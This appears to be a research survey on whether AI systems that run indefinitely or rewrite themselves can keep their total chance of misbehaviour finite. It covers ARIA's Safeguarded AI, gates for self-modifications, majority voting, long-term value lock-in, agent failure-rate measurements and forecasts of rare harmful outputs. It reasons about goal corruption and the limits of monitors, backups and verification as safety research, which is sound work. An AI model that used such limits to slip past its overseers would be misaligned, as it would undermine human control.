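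Dalrymple and colleagues use a product instead. If their model of the world is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a system that provably meets its specification in the model should meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million and the system runs for a million steps, this lower bound is 37%. The same product would improve Zhong and Zhu's bound, because they limit the risk at each step given everything that has happened before. But the product also shrinks to zero as n grows.

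Daumas and Lester calculate a guarantee against rounding errors that holds for a limited time. Suppose a flight computer adds up 1,000 sensor readings a second, each with an independent error of up to half a unit in the last digit. In ten hours it adds 36 million readings, so the errors could total 18 million units. But most of them cancel out, and the inequality that Daumas and Lester use shows that the total stays within about 17,000 units throughout the flight with probability at least 99%. The bound on the chance of exceeding that limit doubles if the flight lasts twice as long, and in an endless run the total would almost surely pass any limit. The inequality is too weak for the aviation standard of 10⁻⁹, because guaranteeing so small a chance would require a limit of about 55 million units, which is more than the worst case.

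In their work on quantitative safety guarantees, Dalrymple and colleagues allow for both endless and limited deployment. In a limited deployment, the system shuts down or switches to a safe mode at the end of each period unless engineers successfully verify it again. They expect shorter periods to make verification easier, because there is less future behaviour to check. They also mention "mortal" hardware, which provably works only for a limited time.

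Repeated verification, like renewing Banerjee and Raju's guarantee, does not by itself limit the total risk. But if engineers refuse renewal one time in ten, for reasons unrelated to the risk, the formula for an unrelated event applies with periods in place of steps. With a 1% chance of misbehaviour in each period, the total chance is about 9%. A new check reduces the risk in the next period only if it can detect something that would have made that period dangerous.

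The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, runs a programme called Safeguarded AI. The programme's original plan, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), proposed training AI systems with "domain-specific, finite-horizon safety guarantees" for tasks such as balancing an electricity grid. A typical certificate would show that if one condition holds at time t₀, the probability of another condition at a later time t₁ is within a certain range. To cover the whole period, the second condition has to be that harm has occurred at some point by t₁. A backup controller would take over if verification of the main controller failed.

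ARIA has since cancelled the machine-learning part of the programme that had this aim. In the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann explains that AI had advanced faster than expected, and that the agency moved the £18 million set aside for this work into tools for mathematical modelling and verification. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027. Some of the systems ARIA hopes to certify would still combine a main controller, a monitor and a backup. As an example of a safety requirement, Ammann gives an upper limit on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing, but does not specify a time horizon, so engineers who use such a limit will have to choose one. A limit of one in a million per hour allows about an 8% chance of harm over ten years, while a limit of one in a million for the whole ten years is more than 80,000 times stricter.

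## Whether the risk per step can fall fast enough

A system that runs forever at a fixed risk per hour, however low, is certain to misbehave eventually, so a fixed limit on that risk is not enough. To keep the chance of ever misbehaving below one, the risk per hour has to keep falling, fast enough that its sum over all hours stays finite. People who think misbehaviour is certain doubt that a working program can achieve this, while their opponents think good design can.

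### A billion self-modifications

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI safety researcher, raised the problem for an AI that rewrites its own code, perhaps a billion times. He argued that if each rewrite had an independent chance of corrupting the program's goals, those chances would add up to near certainty. Over a billion rewrites, a one-in-a-billion chance each time gives a 63% chance of at least one corruption. Keeping the total to 1% would require a chance of about one in 100 billion each time.

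Yudkowsky accepted some risk, but he wanted a method of self-modification that adds no independent risk with each rewrite, and he thought formal proof might provide one. If the program proves every change safe from the same axioms, and chips carry out the proofs reliably, the main danger is that the axioms are wrong about the world. All billion changes share that danger, so if its probability is 1%, the total risk is still about 1% after the last change.

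This idea led to research on "tiling" agents, which approve building successors very like themselves, with similar goals. Yudkowsky announced the first paper on them in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. The work ran into the obstacle from Löb's theorem that also produces the procrastination paradox. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski continues this work by asking which properties of an agent persist when it can modify itself.

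Some online commenters on Yudkowsky's argument thought he had overlooked other ways out. One noted that the risk per step need not be zero if it falls quickly. Risks of 1%, 0.1%, 0.01% and so on add up to only about 1.1%. Another asked what would make the risks fall that fast. A program could use its growing computing power to check each change more thoroughly, but it could also keep the risk at one in ten billion per change and use the computing power for something else, in which case it would almost surely corrupt its goals eventually.

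Another participant argued that a bug need not survive a billion rewrites, because the fourth or tenth version might find and fix it. The reply was that a bug in the code that looks for bugs may prevent its own detection or add more bugs. Another objection was that the corruptions may not be independent. If they come from a design flaw that every version shares, the case is like the backup program that might be a faulty copy, and ten good rewrites are evidence that there is no flaw.

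### A gate for self-modifications

Scrivens asks whether a gate that accepts or rejects a program's proposed changes can keep the total risk finite without stopping all improvement. Let δₙ be the chance that the gate accepts the n-th change if it is unsafe, and aₙ the chance that it accepts the change if it is safe. He makes two demands:

1. δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + ⋯ is finite.
2. a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + ⋯ is infinite.

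A gate that rejects every change meets only the first demand. Even if a gate meets the first demand, it may still accept some unsafe changes, though almost surely only finitely many.

He proves that a gate cannot meet both demands if it judges changes by features that safe and unsafe changes share, and if δₙ is at most c/nᵖ for some p above one. The main idea is easiest to see with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Let L(x) be how many times more common the features x are among safe changes than among unsafe ones. The chance of accepting a safe change is the average of L over unsafe changes, counting L as zero wherever the gate rejects. By the inequality, the square of this average is at most δₙ times the average of L² over all unsafe changes. So

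aₙ ≤ K√δₙ,

where K depends only on how much the two kinds of change overlap. If the features follow two bell curves one standard deviation apart, K is about 1.65. With δₙ = 1/n³, the gate can then accept fewer than five safe changes on average in an endless run, even if every proposal is safe.

With δₙ = 1/n², the square root gives only K/n, which has an infinite sum. Scrivens therefore uses Hölder's inequality, which replaces the square root with a power closer to one. The power 3/4 turns 1/n² into 1/n^1.5, which has a finite sum. The same method works for δₙ = 1/n^p with any p above one, provided that very large values of L are rare enough.

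The proof fails for some risks that fall more slowly but still have a finite sum, such as 1/(n(ln n)²). For two bell curves, the best classifier meets both demands with this schedule, so they are compatible in principle, even for a gate that relies on statistics.

Such a gate still accepts few changes. Scrivens calculates the most it can accept if the values of δₙ over a million steps add up to one. It accepts the most when every δₙ is one in a million. With bell curves one standard deviation apart, the gate then accepts a safe change with probability 0.000087, or about 87 in a million steps. He compares this with 500,000 for a gate that accepts only changes it can prove safe, assuming it can prove half of the safe ones.

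The ceiling of 87 depends heavily on how much the curves overlap. If they were three standard deviations apart, the ceiling would be about 40,000. Scrivens reports separations below 0.1 in three systems, which would bring the ceiling below two. The budget also allows a lot of risk, since a gate that received a million unsafe proposals would have a 63% chance of accepting at least one.

His example of a sound gate starts from parameters known to be safe by some margin m. If moving the parameters a distance d changes the program's behaviour by at most L × d, where L is now a fixed number, then any move shorter than m/L is safe. The gate accepts those moves and rejects the rest, so every δₙ is zero.

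The difference between these gates comes from the information they use, although Scrivens attributes it to classification versus verification. A trained classifier that measured the distance from the original parameters could draw the same boundary, because no unsafe change lies within it. The number of accepted changes is also a poor measure of improvement, because the gate may accept changes forever while the program stays within the same small region. Before the program can leave that region, somebody has to prove that a new starting point is safe too.

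Scrivens tested this gate on GPT-2, a small 2019 language model, with 147,456 adjustable parameters. A change counted as safe if the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its original value. All 50 random changes inside the boundary were safe, but on their own, 50 successes are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 6%. The boundary also doesn't prove that changes inside it are safe, because he set it by estimating L from samples and multiplying the estimate by five. For systems with up to 17,408 parameters, he gives a bound on L that does not rely on sampling. The gate accepted about 35% of safe changes, and of 100 changes outside the boundary, only eight were unsafe.

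### Copies and majority votes

Proof can remove risk from each step, but the hardware that carries out the steps can still fail. Engineers can reduce this risk by running each step on several machines and using the most common answer. Suppose each machine errs independently with probability 1%. The chance that most of them are wrong is about one in 3,400 with three machines, one in 100,000 with five, and one in three million with seven.

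For any odd number k of machines, each particular pattern of errors in which most machines are wrong has probability at most (0.01 × 0.99)^(k/2). There are 2ᵏ⁻¹ such patterns. So the chance of a wrong majority is at most

½ × (4 × 0.01 × 0.99)^(k/2),

which is less than ½ × (1/5)ᵏ.

With a fixed number of machines, the risk never falls, and a wrong majority is certain to occur eventually. If the office instead uses k machines at step n, where k is at least 2 log₅(n + 1), then (1/5)ᵏ is at most 1/(n + 1)², and the risks over all steps add up to less than 33%. Adding four more machines at every step divides this bound by 625, to about 0.05%.

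The number of machines grows slowly. Excluding the extra four, it is 19 at step one million and 27 at step one billion. A computer that takes a billion steps a second for a trillion years would need only 83 by the end. The result that a noisy machine of fixed size almost surely misbehaves does not apply here, because the number of machines keeps growing.

After each vote, the machines must also adopt the majority's answer, or their errors would accumulate. If a single device counts the votes and has a fixed risk of error, adding machines cannot bring the total risk below that level. In 1952 John von Neumann showed how to avoid relying on one counter by duplicating the voting devices as well. The device that carries out the decision must also be duplicated. For example, the office could keep many copies of its files, each under a separate controller, so that no single controller can delete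 them all.

The computer scientist Péter Gács later designed an endless row of identical cells that can store information and compute forever, even though each cell errs with a small fixed probability at every step. The design keeps the chance of a wrong value at any given place and time small, but it doesn't limit the chance that an error ever occurs, so whether such a machine ever misbehaves depends on how its owners use its answers.

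### Preserving values for a trillion years

*AGI and Lock-in* (Forethought, 2023) applies error correction to whole institutions. It assumes that people have built AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. The paper argues that such AI could preserve detailed values without loss, and run an institution that pursues them for millions and plausibly trillions of years. It claims only that this is possible, not that it is likely or desirable.

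Forethought notes that the hardware needed to keep the total error rate constant over a computation of w operations grows only in proportion to log w. The calculation assumes that faults are independent. This is reasonable for small hardware errors but not for a meteor that hits a whole computer, so Forethought recommends storing copies in many places.

An AI that keeps learning may come to interpret its goals differently, even if its data is perfectly preserved. Forethought suggests often resetting AI systems to a tested state and starting fresh copies of the original to judge new situations. Large numbers of systems with slightly different backgrounds could also vote. If these measures failed, the institution could stop philosophical or even technological progress to avoid situations that might change its values.

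A simple model shows why going back to the original helps. Suppose each modification adds a random error, drawn from a bell curve centered at zero, to the program's goals, and the program misbehaves if its goals move more than one unit from the original. The chance that an error is more than x standard deviations from zero is at most e^(−x²/2). Suppose also that engineers always start from the original and gradually improve their methods, so that the standard deviation at the n-th modification is 1/(2√ln n). The risk at that modification is then at most e^(−2 ln n) = 1/n². The sum of these risks over all modifications is finite, even though the standard deviation falls only to about 0.11 by the billionth modification.

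If they start from the latest version instead, the errors accumulate. After 100 modifications, the standard deviation of the total error is about 2.7 units, and the program almost surely exceeds the limit eventually. If they start from the original every time but never improve their methods, the risk per step stays fixed, and eventual misbehaviour is also certain.

Forethought also expects that an institution could become more stable over time, first planning for decades and then for centuries. If its risk of collapse were 1% in the first century and halved every century after that, its total risk of collapse would be at most 2%. By the same reasoning used to argue that misbehaviour is certain, a society with some fixed chance each year of entering a permanently stable state will probably enter one eventually, though that state need not be a good one.

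Forethought is most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, which would require no progress. It thinks a trillion-year society is more likely than not possible, leaving aside the danger of meeting aliens. It also says it cannot identify and rule out every possible source of drift.

### Faults that copies share

Ellen and Landry think this appeal to error correction rests on a misunderstanding of what it can do. Ellen accepts that a machine can check whether a stored bit has changed. But an error in a circuit is much easier to define than an error in a neural network's judgement, and we learn little about detecting errors of judgement from correcting errors in circuits. He also argues that it takes many pieces of code to track the effects of one piece of code, and that those effects may spread before any check finishes.

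Ellen's *Deconfusing ‘AI’ and ‘evolution’* extends the argument to the hardware, where natural selection would act on small variations between replacement parts. It claims that anyone who denies that evolution would follow has to assume that none of quadrillions of variants ever has an advantage.

That assumption is stronger than necessary. If a variant's numbers would grow by a factor of 1.03 each generation, but inspections remove 10% of its copies, the factor becomes 1.03 × 0.9 = 0.927, and the variant dies out despite its advantage. But the inspectors have to recognise the variant, and Ellen claims they would miss most of the variants that matter.

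The critics proposed building a successor with so much error correction that its code would almost certainly not be corrupted before the end of the universe. Ellen replied that error correction does not have this "magical quality". Another suggestion was to divide control among several largely independent AIs, so that the others could restrain any one that went wrong. Ellen replied that human democracies work because their members have similar needs, whereas machines and humans do not have similar needs.

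Shared faults are the more serious problem. Suppose that every step carries a one-in-a-billion chance of a fault that affects all the machines together, such as a rare input exposing a flaw in their common design. Majority voting cannot reduce the risk per step below one in a billion, however many machines there are, so misbehaviour is eventually certain.

The risk of shared faults must also fall fast enough for the sum to stay finite. Using different designs, suppliers and locations can reduce this risk, but adding more identical copies cannot. Ellen and Landry are right that independence at the level of bits does not imply independence at the level of decisions, but they have not shown that the risk of shared faults must stay above a fixed level.

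### Measured failure rates

Measurements of AI agents give some idea of how the risk changes during a task. The evaluator METR gave agents software and research tasks of different lengths, where a task's length is the time people take to do it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that each agent has a constant chance of failing for every minute a person would need to do the task. Its time horizon would then be a half-life, so an agent that succeeds at half of all one-hour tasks would succeed at a quarter of two-hour tasks.

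If the failure rate is constant, the horizon for 80% success should be about a third of the horizon for 50%, and the horizon for 99% about a seventieth. The best agent at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, which implies an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR's estimate was 15 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. Across models, however, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, whereas a constant rate would make them about three times shorter.

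Ord gave up the constant rate in February 2026. A new analysis by Gus Hamilton had fitted a Weibull curve, which gives the chance of getting through a task of length t as

S(t) = e^(−(t/s)ᵏ).

Here s sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant if k is 1, falls during the task if k is less than 1, and rises if k is more than 1. Ord reports in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that k was about 0.6 for most AI agents and 0.37 for humans. An agent with a one-hour horizon and k = 0.6 would succeed at about 6% of ten-hour tasks, compared with 0.1% at a constant rate.

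A falling failure rate is not enough to make long-run success possible. The total hazard up to time t is (t/s)ᵏ, which grows without limit for every k above zero, so even at the human value of k = 0.37, the chance of never failing is zero. The success probability also tends to zero in METR's own curve, which fits about equally well. Both curves therefore assume certain failure in the long run, regardless of the data.

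The decline may also come from mixing tasks of different difficulty, just as the risk fell for the backup program that might be a faulty copy. Ord mentioned this possibility in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a curve of success against task length cannot rule out a failure rate that rises within each task.

Repeated attempts at the same tasks can help show whether the risk changes during a task. If an agent has a constant failure rate λ on a task of length t, it succeeds twice in a row with probability e^(−λt) × e^(−λt) = e^(−2λt), which is also its chance of succeeding once at a task twice as long. The two probabilities remain equal after averaging over tasks with different failure rates, if those rates do not depend on task length. If the risk rises during tasks, succeeding twice is more likely than succeeding once at a task twice as long.

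Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling failure rate in any model's repeated attempts. For the five strongest models in the older of METR's two data releases, he found evidence of a rising rate. That evidence was weaker in the newer release, and disappeared when he used only tasks for which METR had timed real people. His test assumes that attempts are independent and that a long task begins like a shorter one. Without the second assumption, the results may only mean that difficulty for the agent grows faster than the time a human needs. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) also reports an accelerating failure rate, with success collapsing in as few as sixteen steps when agents direct themselves.

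Replacing the agent with a newer one can reduce the risk, even if the risk rises within each task. METR found in 2025 that time horizons were doubling every seven months, and Ord explained this by a failure rate that halves in the same period. Suppose an office always uses the newest agent, and the failure rate starts at one per year and keeps halving every seven months. The total hazard over all time is then about 0.84, which gives a 43% chance of never failing. But this requires the improvement to continue forever. If the amount of work also doubled every seven months, the total hazard would be infinite.

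### Forecasting rare behaviours

Failures on difficult tasks are common enough to count, but dangerous behaviour may be so rare that a test of a thousand queries misses it, even though it appears among the billions that users send later. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates the probability p that the model responds in the undesired way to each test query. The product formula then gives the chance of at least one such response among many queries.

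Much of the risk often comes from a few queries, so Jones and colleagues forecast p, the probability that the worst query in a larger sample produces the undesirable behavior. They found that −log p tends to shrink by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. If the worst of 100 queries produces the behavior once in a million attempts, and the worst of 1,000 does so once in 10,000, the factor is 2/3, because −log₁₀ p falls from 6 to 4. Two more tenfold increases reduce it to about 1.78, so the worst of 100,000 queries would produce the behavior about once in 60 attempts.

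One test on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information used 900 queries to predict the risk from 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses a similar approach to forecast the chance that at least one of n new queries is more dangerous than a chosen threshold.

Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for at most a thousand times as many queries as they had sampled, and assumed that later queries would resemble earlier ones. Attackers who learn from their failures would break this assumption. If queries are instead drawn independently from a fixed distribution and the model does not change, the undesired response is certain to occur eventually unless its average risk per query is exactly zero. The forecasts help developers estimate when that is likely to happen and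 how much time they have to change the model.

### Why a finite record cannot settle the question

No finite record can show whether the risks have a finite sum. Suppose two programs both have a risk of 1/(n + 1)² at step n for the first million steps. After that, the first program's risk keeps following this formula, while the second's becomes 1/(n + 1). If both have behaved well for a million steps, the first has only about a one-in-a-million chance of ever misbehaving. The second is certain to misbehave eventually, and has an even chance of doing so within the next million steps. Yet an observer who knew the exact risk at each of the first million steps still couldn't tell the two programs apart.

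In practice, observers also have to estimate the risks. If a program has a constant risk h of behaving undesirably at each step, its chance of getting through n steps without doing so is (1 − h)ⁿ, which is 5% when h is about 3/n. Observing n steps without undesirable behavior therefore rules out constant risks above about 3/n with 95% confidence. Observing more steps lowers this bound, but the sum 3/1 + 3/2 + 3/3 + ⋯ is infinite, so the bounds can't guarantee that the risk falls fast enough.

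Testing many copies at once can give a better bound for a particular step. To show that the risk at step one million is below 1/n², or one in a trillion, engineers would need about three trillion independent copies to reach that step and none to misbehave there. Each later step would require more copies, and engineers could never test every step.

Concluding that the sum is finite requires a reason why the risk per step will keep falling fast enough, such as a proof that covers every future step or a growing number of machines whose faults are independent. Evidence can support the assumptions behind such a reason, but some doubt will remain. If there is a 1% chance that the assumptions are false, and the chance of ever misbehaving is at most 0.1% when they are true, the overall chance could be as high as about 1.1%.
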